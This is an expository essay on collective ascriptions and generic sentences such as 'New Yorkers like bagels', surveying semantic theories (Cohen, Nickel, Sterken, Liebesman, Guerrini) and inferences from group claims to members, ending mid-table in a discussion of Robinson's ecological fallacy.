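# Collective ascription: when claims about a group are true, and what they say about its members

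## What kinds of claims do we make about groups?

A collective ascription is a statement that gives a property, belief, preference or intention to a group. Examples include "New Yorkers like bagels", "the jury thinks the defendant innocent" and "the company wants a merger". Such statements are common. Broncano-Berrocal's *Pluralistic summativism about group belief* includes several from the internet, among them one about what BP's board believes and another about almost half the Russian population.

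Even the bagel sentence, which looks like the easiest of these, is hard to check by counting. Liking is something individual people do, but it is unclear how many New Yorkers must like bagels for the sentence to be true. A thousand who can't stand them would not make it false. The sentence also doesn't specify how many New Yorkers like bagels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* illustrates this with ravens: if someone asks how many ravens are black, "most ravens are black" is an answer and "ravens are black" is not. Nor can we assume a silent "most", because "books are paperbacks" sounds false even though most books are paperbacks. Prevalence, the share of a group's members who have the property, affects whether people accept such a sentence, but other things matter too, and semanticists have rival theories of what they are.

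Part of the difficulty is that sentences with the same grammatical shape make quite different kinds of claim.

### Each of them, or all of them together

"The children are asleep" is true because each child is asleep. This is a distributive reading, in which the predicate is true of each member individually. "The students surrounded the building" has a collective reading, in which the predicate is true of the students together but not of each student.

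Champollion's *Distributivity, collectivity, and cumulativity* gives a working test for distributive predicates. A predicate is distributive if "three people ..." and "three people each ..." are both acceptable with it and each sentence entails the other. "Sneezed" passes, but "gathered" fails because "three people each gathered" doesn't make sense. The test uses "three people" instead of "the people" because plurals with "the" allow exceptions and numerals don't. For example, after a press conference someone can truthfully say that the reporters asked the president questions, even if a few reporters sat silent.

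Many predicates can apply either to a group jointly or to each of its members. For example, "The children drew a picture" (Lasersohn 2011, *Mass nouns and plurals*) can mean that they drew one picture together or that each child drew one. Adding "together" forces the joint reading, and adding "each" forces the second, distributive one. Without either word, people seem to prefer the joint reading. In an experiment with German speakers that Champollion reviews, four out of five participants understood a sentence like "they built a raft" non-distributively.

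Linguists dispute whether such sentences have two meanings or one loose meaning. Lasersohn argues for two. Suppose John and Mary each earned exactly $5,000. Then "John and Mary earned exactly $10,000" is true, and so is "John and Mary earned exactly $5,000". If there were only one meaning, the pair would have earned two different exact amounts. Champollion reports an opposing argument from Schwarzschild and Kratzer. A mobster orders an underling to make sure that "those guys" don't win a car in a lottery. The underling has to prevent both a joint win and separate wins, but if the order were ambiguous, complying with one of its meanings should be enough. Eye-tracking evidence favours ambiguity. Frazier and colleagues found that readers slowed down and looked back more when "each" appeared late in a sentence about Sam and Maria carrying one suitcase than when "together" appeared in the same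 place. We would expect this if readers had already settled on the joint reading and had to give it up.

If there are two meanings, the difference probably lies in the predicate. John and Mary can meet in a bar and have a beer: they meet together but drink separately, and the sentence has only one subject. Many semanticists therefore attach a hidden operator, written D, to the predicate. For a predicate P and a group x,

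D(P) is true of x if and only if P is true of every member of x.

Whether a claim about a group applies to its members depends on the verb, and sometimes on the group's position in the sentence. The group's name alone does not show it. For example, "the police officers killed Bonnie and Clyde" implies that they killed Bonnie, but not that Sheriff Jordan, one of the officers, killed the pair.

"Like bagels" passes Champollion's test, since three people like bagels exactly when each of them does. So something other than the verb must explain why "New Yorkers like bagels" can be true even if some New Yorkers don't like them.

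### General statements and statements about a kind

"New Yorkers like bagels" is a generic, a general statement with no word of quantity. Not every bare plural is generic. "New Yorkers are on the front lawn" is about some particular New Yorkers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two tests that distinguish it from the bagel sentence. The first is to widen the subject. If New Yorkers are on the lawn, then Americans are on the lawn, but New Yorkers can like bagels even if it isn't true that Americans do. The second is to insert "usually", which barely changes the meaning of the bagel sentence but turns the lawn sentence into a different claim.

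"Dodos are extinct" is a claim about the kind, because no individual dodo can be extinct. A common test is to make the subject singular. "A tiger is striped" works as a general statement, but "a dodo is extinct" does not.

The singular test can mislead. "A New Yorker likes bagels" also sounds odd, at least as a remark about the city's residents, even though individual people can like bagels. In *Revisiting kind predication*, Guerrini (2024) argues that the singular form allows only law-like generalizations, while the plural also allows accidental ones. "Madrigals are polyphonic" and "a madrigal is polyphonic" are both fine, because being polyphonic is part of what makes something a madrigal. "Madrigals are popular" is true but "a madrigal is popular" is not, because madrigals merely happen to be popular. In an accidental generalization, the predicate distributes over the actual members of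 the kind, with the same tolerance for exceptions as in the sentence about the reporters. On this analysis, "New Yorkers like bagels" would ordinarily mean roughly the same as "the people of New York like bagels", which is distributive and allows some exceptions. It could also be a law-like claim, if the speaker means that liking bagels is part of being a real New Yorker. A safer check for claims about the kind itself is to try the predicate on one named individual. "Maria likes bagels" makes sense, but "Dino is extinct" does not.

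Some plural statements can be true when different members fit different parts of the statement, even if no single member fits all of it. For example, "Elephants live in Africa and Asia" can be true without any elephant living in both. Linguists call this a cumulative reading.

### Names that stand for some of the people

A sentence that begins "Russia believed" can be about different groups of people. Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, compares two examples: that in 1916 Russia believed Rasputin was evil, and that in 1917 Russia believed Germany's demands at the Brest-Litovsk peace talks would be milder than they proved to be. The natural reading of the first is about Russians in general. The second is about a handful of diplomats, perhaps only the chief negotiators. Pettigrew argues that in both, the nation's name works by metonymy, the use of a name for one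 thing to refer to something closely connected with it. Writers often use place names this way. *Target Word Masking for Location Metonymy Resolution* (2020), a paper on how software can detect the practice, gives the example "Vancouver welcomes you" and cites earlier estimates that around 13–20% of place names in text are metonymic.

The predicate often shows that a name is being used as a metonym. In "Downing Street is holding a press conference", "Downing Street" must mean the government, because a street can't hold a press conference. The predicate "believes" doesn't show whom "Russia" stands for, because every group it might stand for consists of people with beliefs. A practical test is to replace the name with a description of the people (most Russians, the cabinet, the delegation) and see which version the speaker would stand by. This takes background knowledge. Pettigrew notes that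 the imperial family mostly thought well of Rasputin, so the 1916 sentence would be false of them. It would be true of the noblemen who murdered him, but hardly worth saying. A listener who knows neither fact has less evidence about whom the speaker meant.

### Three kinds of collective attitude

Even when it is clear which people a speaker means, a claim about what they believe or want can be true in different ways. Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, contrasts the claim that people in a park believed it was going to rain with the claim that a court believed a defendant had committed the act. The first may just mean that each person believed it, while the second can be appropriate even if most of the court's members do not share the belief.

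Christian List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, sorts these cases into aggregate, common and corporate attitudes.

An aggregate attitude is a summary of the members' attitudes. It comes from an aggregation rule, which is a function, such as majority or average, that takes the members' attitudes and returns one for the group. "Teenagers like Facebook" ascribes an aggregate attitude, and it can be true of people who share nothing but their age.

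A common attitude is one that every member of a group holds, believes the others hold, believes the others believe everyone holds, and so on. One example is the belief that a banknote is worth something, and the note keeps its value because people hold this belief in common.

A corporate attitude is one that a group itself holds, as an agent with beliefs, goals and a capacity to act on them. List thinks the US Supreme Court can arguably have such attitudes, but the people who happen to be in Times Square at a given moment cannot.

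These three can differ completely. A state may act, through its intelligence services, on beliefs that most of its citizens have never considered. Much of the philosophical debate is about which of the three, if any, should be called group belief. The simplest view is that a group believes whatever all or most of its members believe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes this view and the objections to it. Philosophers also disagree about what it takes for a group to be an agent at all.

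### A thousand New Yorkers

In an invented population of 1,000 New Yorkers, 620 like bagels, 230 are indifferent and 150 dislike them. Of the 1,000, 880 live in four of the city's boroughs and 120 live in the fifth.

| Where they live | People | Like bagels | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four boroughs together | 880 | 572 | 65% |
| Fifth borough | 120 | 48 | 40% |
| Whole city | 1,000 | 620 | 62% |

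Outside the city, 48% of people like bagels.

Whether these New Yorkers have an aggregate attitude of liking bagels depends on the rule used to combine their individual attitudes. By simple majority they like bagels, since 620 of the thousand do and only 501 are needed. If the rule requires two thirds, they don't, since that would take 667. A rule that scores liking as 1, indifference as 0 and dislike as −1 gives an average of 0.47, which is positive but well below the maximum of 1. If the 230 indifferent people came to dislike bagels, that average would fall to 0.24, but the majority result would stay the same. The group has no common attitude of liking bagels, because 380 people don't like them. It has no corporate attitude either, unless "New York" refers to a body such as the city government, which could adopt a policy on bagels regardless of what the thousand eat.

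We can't tell from these figures alone whether the sentence "New Yorkers like bagels" is true of the thousand. Its truth may depend on the 62%, on the gap between 62% and the 48% elsewhere, or on something that no such count measures. People who believe the sentence usually want to use it for something practical, such as deciding what to bring to breakfast with a New Yorker, who may well live in the fifth borough. So there are two questions to ask about any collective ascription. What do the group's members have to be like for it to be true? If it is true, what can we conclude about one of them?

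## What would make "New Yorkers like bagels" true?

The obvious words of quantity, "all", "most" and "some", don't explain in general what makes sentences like this true. Whichever one we put in front of "New Yorkers" to spell out the meaning, the same word gives the wrong result for other sentences of the same form.

"Ducks lay eggs" is true even though male ducks and ducklings don't lay any, so it can't mean that all ducks lay eggs. As we have seen, "most" is wrong for "books are paperbacks", because it would make that false sentence true. It is also wrong for "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", which is true even though fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. "Some" would work for the mosquitoes, but it would also make "books are paperbacks" true.

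No other minimum share would do better. Every duck that lays eggs is female, so at least as many ducks are female as lay eggs. Any minimum low enough to make "ducks lay eggs" true would also make "ducks are female" true, and people reject that claim.

A claim about a group can be false even if every present member has the property. Nickel (2008), in *Generics and the Ways of Normality*, imagines that someone has painted all the ravens white. "Ravens are black" could still be true then, and "ravens are white" would be false. Cohen, in *Generics, Frequency Adverbs, and Probability*, gives a similar case in which every current Supreme Court judge happens to have a prime Social Security number. "Every Supreme Court judge has a prime Social Security number" is then true, but "Supreme Court judges have prime Social Security numbers" isn't.

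Speakers are also less sure about generics than about sentences with quantifying words. When Cohen informally asked people whether "birds fly" is true, some said yes, but many hesitated and brought up penguins. Almost everyone agreed that "birds usually fly" is true.

### An operator nobody pronounces

Most semanticists think that "New Yorkers like bagels" contains an operator that speakers don't pronounce. They call it Gen and model it on adverbs such as "always" and "usually". Following the philosopher David Lewis, they divide a sentence with such an adverb into three parts. "When a number is even, it is always divisible by two" becomes

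Always x [x is an even number] [x is divisible by two].

The first bracket, called the restrictor, picks out the cases that the sentence is about. The second, called the scope, gives the condition they have to meet. The adverb determines how many of the cases must meet it. The bagel sentence has the same form:

Gen x [x is a New Yorker] [x likes bagels].

This structure explains why some generics have two meanings. *Generic Excluded Middle* (Kirkpatrick, 2023) discusses the standard example, "typhoons arise in this part of the Pacific". It can mean that typhoons in general start there, or that this part of the Pacific is a place where typhoons start, perhaps one of several. The restrictor contains "typhoons" for the first meaning and "this part of the Pacific" for the second.

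The brackets leave open how many New Yorkers have to like bagels. That depends on what Gen means, and no known language has a word for Gen that we could study directly.

### Normal members

Many generics seem to be about what is normal. Dogs have four legs, and a dog with three has usually had an accident or a birth defect. Asher, Morreau and Pelletier, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, turned this into a truth condition:

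"Ks are F" is true if and only if each K would be F if things went as normally as possible for it in the relevant respect.

On this account, a three-legged dog doesn't make "dogs have four legs" false, because it would have had four legs if things had gone normally. The account also supports inferences about individuals, since it gives us a reason to expect that a dog we haven't seen has four legs.

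The mosquitoes are the main counterexample, since it isn't normal for a mosquito to carry West Nile virus. Ducks are a problem too, because a male duck that lays no eggs is normal. Pelletier and Asher suggested that "ducks lay eggs" is tacitly about female ducks only. But if we can narrow the subject like that, "ducks are female" should also be true.

On this account, the bagel sentence is true only if each of the 380 New Yorkers who don't like bagels would like them if things had gone more normally. We can usually say what went wrong with a three-legged dog, but it is hard to say what went wrong for the 230 people who are indifferent to bagels. Cohen objects more generally that we can observe only the actual world, so we cannot find out what happens in perfectly normal worlds.

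Nickel keeps the idea of normality but allows a kind to have more than one way of being normal:

"Ks are F" is true if and only if there is a way of being a normal K such that the Ks that are normal in that way are F.

The best case for this account is "cats are black, white, and ginger". If we treat the three colours as a single condition, each cat has to be all three at once. If we read "and" as "or", then "cats are black, white, ginger, and paisley" should follow, and it doesn't. Saying separately that most cats are black, most are white and most are ginger doesn't help, because each claim is false. On Nickel's reading, black, white and ginger are each a normal colour for a cat. The account also covers "turtles grow old", which is true although predators kill most turtles soon after they hatch.

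What counts as normal depends on what we are trying to explain. Dobermans are born with floppy ears, which breeders cut into points. "Dobermans have floppy ears" is true in a discussion of how dogs evolved and false in a discussion of what breeds look like. According to Nickel, this is because we ignore the breeders' work in the first discussion and take it into account in the second.

Nguyen's *The Radical Account of Bare Plural Generics* objects with another case of painted ravens. A player who has to guess the colour of a randomly chosen raven says "ravens are black", not knowing that someone has painted them all white. The statement seems false, but black is still a normal colour for a raven. Nickel could reply that the game makes the paint relevant, just as a discussion of breeds makes the cutting relevant. The reply is reasonable, but it means we can't apply the theory until we know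 what the speaker is interested in.

On Nickel's account, "New Yorkers like bagels" could be true even if only 200 of the thousand New Yorkers liked them, as long as growing up among bagel shops is one of the things that normally shape a New Yorker's tastes and people shaped that way like bagels. But the 150 who dislike bagels may be normal New Yorkers too. Then "New Yorkers dislike bagels" would also be true, which seems wrong.

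### Probable members

In Cohen's theory the 62% matters directly. There are two ways for a generic to be true.

Absolute: "Ks are F" is true if a K is more likely than not to be F.

Relative: "Ks are F" is true if a K is more likely to be F than a member of the relevant alternative groups is.

In both cases we count only individuals that have either F or one of its alternatives. The alternatives to laying eggs are other ways of producing offspring, such as giving birth to live young, so we leave out ducks that produce no offspring, and most of the rest lay eggs. The alternative to being female is being male, so for "ducks are female" we count every duck, and only about half are female. This is the strongest argument for the absolute condition, because it makes "ducks lay eggs" true and "ducks are female" false, which no minimum share of all ducks could do.

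Cohen defines probability as a long-run frequency across possible futures in which things continue much as they have so far. This accounts for the example of the judges, since the pattern in their Social Security numbers would disappear as new judges joined the court. It also explains how "Mary handles the mail from Antarctica" can be true before any such mail has arrived.

The relative condition covers claims like "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus." Very few mosquitoes carry the virus, but a mosquito is more likely to carry it than some other insect is. According to *Relative Readings*, the word "many" can work in a similar way. "Many New Yorkers like bagels" can mean that the proportion of people who like bagels is higher in New York than elsewhere.

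But a higher proportion than elsewhere isn't always enough. Leslie (2007) points out that humans are roughly the only species with one-legged members, yet "humans are one-legged" is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another counterexample, from Nickel. Suppose that some Dutch sailors are among the best in the world, and that the Dutch have a larger proportion of such sailors than the Germans or the French, but that most Dutch sailors are very bad at sailing. "Dutchmen are good sailors" sounds false, even though it meets the relative condition.

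Cohen adds a requirement called homogeneity: if people naturally divide a group into parts, the probability condition has to hold in every part. Most books are paperbacks, but "books are paperbacks" fails this requirement because, if we divide books by genre, one of the parts is encyclopaedias, which usually have hard covers. "Books are usually paperbacks" is fine because "usually" doesn't carry the requirement.

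Cohen (2004), in *Generics and Mental Representations*, gives an example close to the bagel case. A friend who speaks only English is worried about visiting Israel, and Cohen reassures her by saying "Israelis speak English". If she spends the whole visit in a town where nobody speaks it, she can fairly complain that Cohen misled her, but she couldn't if Cohen had said "Israelis generally speak English".

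For the thousand New Yorkers, the results are as follows.

| Condition | Who counts | Share who like bagels | Must be above | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Everyone | 0.62 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Absolute | Only people who like or dislike bagels | 0.81 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Relative | Everyone | 0.62 | 0.48 | Yes |
| Absolute, in the fifth borough | Everyone there | 0.40 | 0.50 | No |
| Relative, in the fifth borough | Everyone there | 0.40 | 0.48 | No |

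In the second row, disliking counts as the only alternative to liking, so the 230 indifferent people are excluded and the share becomes 620 out of 770. We can't make the same change to the relative condition without knowing how many people outside the city are indifferent.

The last two rows matter only if boroughs are a natural way to divide New Yorkers in the conversation. Cohen draws on psychology to say when a division is natural. In an experiment by Sadler and Shoben, people judged how similar various professions were. When the experimenters told them to think like a tax auditor, they compared the professions partly by how likely their members were to commit tax fraud. In the same way, boroughs would matter to two people deciding where to open a bagel shop, but might not matter to someone in Ohio talking about New York food.

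If boroughs matter, the sentence is not true when we count everyone, but it may be true if we leave out the indifferent. Suppose indifference is equally common in every borough. Then about 28 of the 120 people in the fifth borough are indifferent, 48 like bagels and 44 dislike them. Among those with a definite view, 52% like bagels, so the absolute condition holds there too. The sentence can therefore be true or not true of the same thousand people, depending on whether indifferent people count and whether anyone is thinking about boroughs.

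In Cohen's earlier version of the theory, homogeneity is part of the truth condition, so the sentence is false when homogeneity fails. In the 2004 version, homogeneity is a presupposition, something a speaker takes for granted, and a sentence whose presupposition fails is odd rather than false. Homogeneity seems too strict in some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments in which adults readily accepted a generic when only one natural part of the kind had the property.

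Probability theories are still used to analyse claims about people. Stegenga's *The Natural Probability Theory of Stereotypes* (2024) analyses sentences such as "Canadians are nice" in terms of conditional probabilities and adds a naturalness requirement.

### What people believe and what speakers intend

Some theorists think that a generic of the form "Ks are F" is true if and only if the stereotypical K is F. This works well for "sharks attack bathers", since the stereotypical shark attacks bathers even though very few sharks do. But stereotypes can be false. Many people may think of snakes as slimy, but they aren't, so "snakes are slimy" isn't true. And if the stereotypical New Yorker likes bagels, the theory implies that "New Yorkers like bagels" is true even if only 20 of the thousand like them. The theory is more plausible as an explanation of why people say such things than of when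 those things are true.

Rachel Sterken argues that the meaning of Gen changes with the context, as the meaning of "here" does. The context determines which individuals count and how many of them must have the property. Parents teaching a child about cats would be wrong to say "cats are black", since that would seem to require all cats to be black. But a pupil asked what colours cats are can truthfully say "cats are black", because in that context it is enough that some cats are. On her view, a generic expresses the generalization the speaker intends, provided a suitably idealised listener could recognise that intention.

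The bagel sentence then has different truth conditions on different occasions. Suppose a caterer asks what to order for the thousand New Yorkers, and someone truly answers "New Yorkers like bagels", meaning that plenty of them would be happy with bagels. If the caterer wants a single dish that everyone will like, the same answer is false, because 380 of them don't like bagels.

The main objection is that this makes generics too flexible, because "Tigers don't have stripes" is false whatever the speaker intends. Sterken also has to say that people are mistaken when they accept "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus".

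Nguyen goes further and denies that there is any Gen. Nguyen thinks a generic is incomplete in the way that "Ann is ready" is incomplete until we know what she is ready for, and that speakers complete it in different ways. Sally tells a friend who is short of money, "Lottery tickets are losers." She means that almost all of them are, which is true. Donald has signed a contract to give a billion dollars to any future lottery winner. When he defends his decision with the same sentence, he means that all of them are, which is false.

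Nguyen also uses an invented sentence, "zorks flibbet". Even if we knew what zorks and flibbetting were, we might not know whether all zorks had to flibbet for it to be true, or only some, or only normal ones. If Nguyen is right, "New Yorkers like bagels" is neither true nor false in itself, and we can only use the figures to check whether a particular speaker's claim is true. Nguyen leaves open which completions are possible, so the view also has trouble with the tigers, because it doesn't yet explain why nobody can use "tigers don't have stripes" to say something true.

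### A property of the kind itself

David Liebesman thinks that all generics are claims about a kind, as "dodos are extinct" is. "New Yorkers" is the name of a kind, and

"New Yorkers like bagels" is true if and only if the kind New Yorkers likes bagels.

The idea that such plurals name kinds comes from Carlson's *A Unified Analysis of the English Bare Plural*. Carlson showed that a plural without an article doesn't behave like the plural of a noun with "a". "An accident happened today at 3, 4:30, and 6" sounds as if the same accident happened three times, but "accidents happened today at 3, 4:30, and 6" doesn't.

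*Generics Oversimplified* (Leslie 2015) sets out Liebesman's reasons and replies to them. One of his reasons is that "mosquitoes are widespread and irritating" is a good sentence. Only a kind can be widespread, so if the sentence has a single subject, the kind must be irritating too. Another is that no language has a word for Gen. Liebesman explains how a kind could like bagels by comparing kinds with ordinary objects, which get properties from their parts in various ways. A table is wooden if most of its parts are, but it touches the wall if a few of them do.

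Leslie replies that "tigers are not kinds" sounds true, while "Panthera tigris is not a kind" sounds false. If "tigers" were just a name for the kind, the two sentences should be true or false together. A second problem comes from "cats lick themselves". If "cats" is a name, the sentence means only that cats lick cats, which could be true even if no cat licked itself. Similarly, "New Yorkers prefer their own bagel shop" would mean that New Yorkers prefer New Yorkers' bagel shops. We need something like Gen to get the natural meaning, in which each New Yorker prefers his or her own.

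We also can't use the theory to work out whether 620 of the thousand New Yorkers are enough to make the sentence true, because Liebesman doesn't expect to find a general rule for when a kind gets a property from its members.

### Accidental generalizations

Guerrini agrees that "New Yorkers" can refer to a kind, and argues that law-like and accidental generalizations differ in which hidden operator they contain. A law-like generalization contains Gen and covers possible New Yorkers as well as actual ones, while an accidental one contains D, the distributive operator, which applies "like bagels" to each actual New Yorker.

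This avoids Leslie's problem with the cats, because D applies "lick themselves" to each cat separately.

It also explains why "a madrigal is popular" sounds odd. "A madrigal" doesn't refer to a plurality, so D has nothing to distribute over. If "a New Yorker likes bagels" sounds equally odd in a given conversation, then "New Yorkers like bagels" is an accidental generalization there.

The predicate alone doesn't settle whether the singular works. "A football hero is popular" is fine, because popularity is part of being a football hero. The situation can also matter, as in an example from Yael Greenberg that Guerrini discusses. If it is a national holiday in Italy, we can say either "Italian restaurants are closed today" or "an Italian restaurant is closed today". If the Italian restaurants in town just happen to be closed, only the plural works.

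"A New Yorker likes bagels" sounds fine when a tour guide is explaining what makes someone a real New Yorker. It sounds about as odd as the madrigal sentence when someone is reporting a survey of the thousand people. So someone who says "New Yorkers like bagels" based on the survey is making an accidental generalization.

That generalization is doubtful. A claim about the reporters at a press conference can be true even if a few of them were silent, but "the people of New York like bagels" sounds like an exaggeration if 38% of them don't. It might still be acceptable in some contexts, such as when the only question is whether a new bagel shop would find customers. Adding "all" allows no exceptions, so "New Yorkers all like bagels" is false if a single New Yorker doesn't.

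Cohen's absolute condition and Guerrini's analysis therefore support different conclusions about the same survey. A share of 62% is well above Cohen's threshold, but a claim about each member would have many exceptions. D can't account for "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" either, since more than 99% of mosquitoes would be exceptions, so that sentence needs some other analysis.

### Why "don't like" is stronger than "not true that they like"

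There are two ways to deny that New Yorkers like bagels. Kirkpatrick calls "it is not the case that New Yorkers like bagels" the negation of the sentence and "New Yorkers don't like bagels" its opposite. The opposite is the stronger claim. Guerrini points out that "the kids are American" means that more or less all of them are, while "the kids are not American" means that more or less none of them are. "Lions don't hunt" likewise comes close to "no lions hunt". Adding "all" weakens the claim, so "lions don't all hunt" means only that some lions don't.

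So "New Yorkers don't like bagels" means roughly that hardly any New Yorkers like them. If only 300 of the thousand liked bagels, that sentence would be false, but "New Yorkers like bagels" would probably be untrue too.

"Maria doesn't like bagels" usually suggests that she dislikes them. A listener may therefore take "New Yorkers don't like bagels" to mean that they dislike bagels, which is true of only 150 of the thousand.

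If the opposite meant the same as the negation, then for any group and any property, either "they do" or "they don't" would be true. Kirkpatrick calls this principle generic excluded middle and argues that it is false. Fair coins are a clear counterexample, since neither "fair coins land heads" nor "fair coins don't land heads" is true. Books are another, since neither "books are paperbacks" nor "books are not paperbacks" is true.

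Kirkpatrick uses this as a test for theories of generics. Liebesman's theory has trouble with it because there is no middle case with names. "John is not happy" is true whenever it isn't the case that John is happy, and the same should hold for "New Yorkers" if it is a name. Liebesman could say that a kind sometimes neither has a property nor lacks it. But then the kind "fair coins" would neither land heads nor not land heads, yet it would have the property of either landing heads or not, which sounds like a contradiction.

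Nickel's theory has a different problem with negative sentences. "Ravens are not white" should rule out white as a normal colour for ravens. But Nickel's truth condition requires only that some normal colour for ravens isn't white, so the sentence would be true if black and white were both normal. In later work Nickel adds a principle to make such sentences stronger, and Kirkpatrick proves that the theory with this principle entails generic excluded middle.

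Kai von Fintel accepts generic excluded middle. On his view, a speaker who uses a generic takes for granted that either all the relevant individuals have the property or none do. Kirkpatrick replies with a standard test for presuppositions. If someone asks "has Elmo stopped smoking?", we can object, "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that Elmo used to smoke." But it would be strange to respond to "are cats black?" by objecting that we had no idea normal cats had to be either all black or all some other colour. Kirkpatrick thinks Cohen's 2004 version leads to generic excluded middle for similar reasons. The earlier version, which makes homogeneity part of the truth condition, doesn't lead to it.

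The principle matters most for groups that are evenly split. Suppose 500 of the thousand New Yorkers like bagels and 500 dislike them. Neither "New Yorkers like bagels" nor "New Yorkers don't like bagels" meets Cohen's absolute condition, which requires more than 0.5. On Guerrini's analysis, neither is true as an accidental generalization, since each has 500 exceptions. "New Yorkers like bagels" could still meet the relative condition, but only that one, because 50% is more than the 48% elsewhere.

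We therefore can't go from "it isn't true that the members of this group want a tax cut" to "the members of this group don't want a tax cut", because they may be divided. We can describe a divided group accurately by saying how many members hold each view, or by using a predicate that applies to the members together, as in "New Yorkers are divided over bagels".

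## If the claim is true of the group, what follows about one member?

Even if "New Yorkers like bagels" is true and Maria is one of the thousand New Yorkers, it doesn't follow that she likes bagels. Concluding that she does would be the fallacy of division, which is assuming that what is true of a group must be true of each member. The mistake is obvious with collective readings. Nobody would conclude from "the students surrounded the building" that one student, Ana, surrounded it. The mistake is easier to make with bagels, because a single person can like bagels.

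How often the inference goes wrong depends on prevalence, which can be very low even when a generic is true, as with the mosquitoes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the share of ticks that carry Lyme disease at about 1%, so anyone who concluded from "ticks carry Lyme disease" that the tick on their arm had it would be wrong about 99 times in 100. People reject "humans are right-handed", but more than 90% of humans are, so a guess that a stranger is right-handed will usually be correct. We therefore can't judge how safe a guess about one member is by asking whether the generic is true.

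Some collective ascriptions let us deduce something about members. If every New Yorker likes bagels and Maria is a New Yorker, then Maria likes bagels. If a group has a common attitude, each member has it, because that is part of the definition of a common attitude. We can deduce less from weaker claims. If New Yorkers' average score for bagels is above zero, on the scale from −1 (dislike) to 1 (like), then at least one of them likes bagels, but we can't deduce who from the average.

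A claim can even be true of a group's average and false of every member. Suppose two people each give three breakfasts a score out of ten. One gives bagels 10, pancakes 2 and cereal 3. The other gives bagels 4, pancakes 8 and cereal 1. The averages are 7, 5 and 2, so on average the pair ranks bagels first, pancakes second and cereal third, but neither person ranks them in that order. *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions* uses simulated data to show that a set of group results in an experiment can likewise form a pattern that no participant's answers match. It also documents published claims that describe only a minority of the participants, sometimes a tiny one.

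### From a proportion to a probability

We can still make reasonable guesses about one member. These inferences are defeasible, which means their conclusions are reasonable given what we know but might stop being reasonable when we learn more. For example, most New Yorkers like bagels and Maria is a New Yorker, so she probably likes them. If we then see her send back a bagel in disgust, we should drop the conclusion, although both premises are still true. A valid deduction, by contrast, stays valid whatever premises we add.

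When we know the proportion, we can say how probable the conclusion is:

If a proportion r of Ks are F, and all we know about an individual that bears on whether it is F is that it is a K, then the probability that it is F, given what we know, is r.

By this rule, Maria has a 0.62 chance of liking bagels. If we guessed "likes bagels" for each of the thousand, we would be right 620 times.

"Given what we know" means that the 0.62 describes how well our information supports the guess. It doesn't mean that Maria likes bagels 62% of the time, or likes them a moderate amount. MATILDA's *Ecological fallacy* gives the example of a survey in which about 1% of teenagers report a panic attack in the past two weeks. We can't conclude that each teenager has a 1% chance of an attack in any two weeks, because a few may have them often and most may never have one. If we know nothing else about a teenager,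 1% is still the best estimate.

### Which group should we use?

If we learn that Maria lives in the fifth borough, the same rule gives 0.40, so we should now guess that she doesn't like them. Both figures are correct, and Maria belongs to both groups. The difficulty of deciding which group's figure to use is called the reference class problem.

A common answer is to use the narrowest group for which we have reliable figures. We would therefore use the figure for the fifth borough rather than the whole city, since the borough is part of the city and reflects more of what we know about Maria. But a group can be too narrow. If we have asked only three people on Maria's street, we can infer little about a fourth from their answers. The narrowest group contains only Maria, and its proportion is either 0 or 1, but to know which, we would already need to know whether the claim is true of her.

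The advice also fails when two groups overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose that Maria works in a bakery, that 50 of the thousand New Yorkers do, and that 40 of those 50 like bagels. The probability that she likes bagels is 0.40 if we go by her borough and 0.80 if we go by her job. If five of the bakery workers live in the fifth borough, these figures are consistent with all five liking bagels and with none of them doing so. We have to find out about those five, or use something other than these figures to judge whether jobs or boroughs have more to do with taste.

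### Comparing two people

"New Yorkers like bagels" may be true because New Yorkers are more likely to like bagels than other people are. We can infer little from that about any particular New Yorker and any particular outsider. Suppose we pick one of each at random, given that 62% of New Yorkers and 48% of people elsewhere like bagels.

| Result | Calculation | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Both like bagels | 0.62 × 0.48 | 30% |
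| Neither does | 0.38 × 0.52 | 20% |
| Only the New Yorker does | 0.62 × 0.52 | 32% |
| Only the outsider does | 0.38 × 0.48 | 18% |

In about half of the draws, either both people like bagels or neither does. If we always bet that the New Yorker likes bagels and the outsider doesn't, we win 32% of the time. When exactly one of them likes bagels, it is the outsider more than a third of the time.

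A comparison between two groups tells us even less about pairs of their members when the property is rare. If we pick a random mosquito and a random insect of a kind that carries West Nile virus less often, then in at least 98% of cases neither insect has the virus.

### Why correlations between places can mislead

Researchers often have figures for places but not for the people who live there. They may know what percentage of each state's population is foreign-born and what percentage can't read, without knowing how many of the foreign-born can't read. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), W. S. Robinson used 1930 US census data on people aged ten and over to examine whether such figures can show how two properties are correlated in individuals.

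A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things go together. It is positive when they tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Robinson calculated correlations across individuals, across the 48 states, and across the nine divisions into which the Census Bureau groups the states.

| Properties | Individuals | States | Divisions |
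|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black and being illiterate | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born and being illiterate | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

About 84% of Black people in the census could read, but someone who had only the figures for divisions in the first row might think that race almost determined who could. In the second row, places with more foreign-born people had less illiteracy, even though foreign-born people were more likely to be illiterate than people born in the United States (about 10% against 3%).

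The percentages of a place's residents who belong to each of two groups don't show how many belong to both. In New England, about 76,000 residents aged ten or over were Black and about 244,000 were illiterate. Those totals are consistent with any number of illiterate Black residents from zero to about 76,000. The census counted about 4,000.

Group totals sometimes narrow down what can be true of the members. If 90% of a town's voters voted yes and 30% of the voters were tenants, then at most 10% of the voters were tenants who voted no, so at least two thirds of the tenants voted yes. But this works only when the two percentages add up to more than 100, so that the groups must overlap.

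An invented example with two regions of 1,000 people each shows how the sign can reverse.

| Region | Foreign-born | Of these, illiterate | Native-born | Of these, illiterate | Whole region illiterate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 300 | 30 (10%) | 700 | 7 (1%) | 3.7% |
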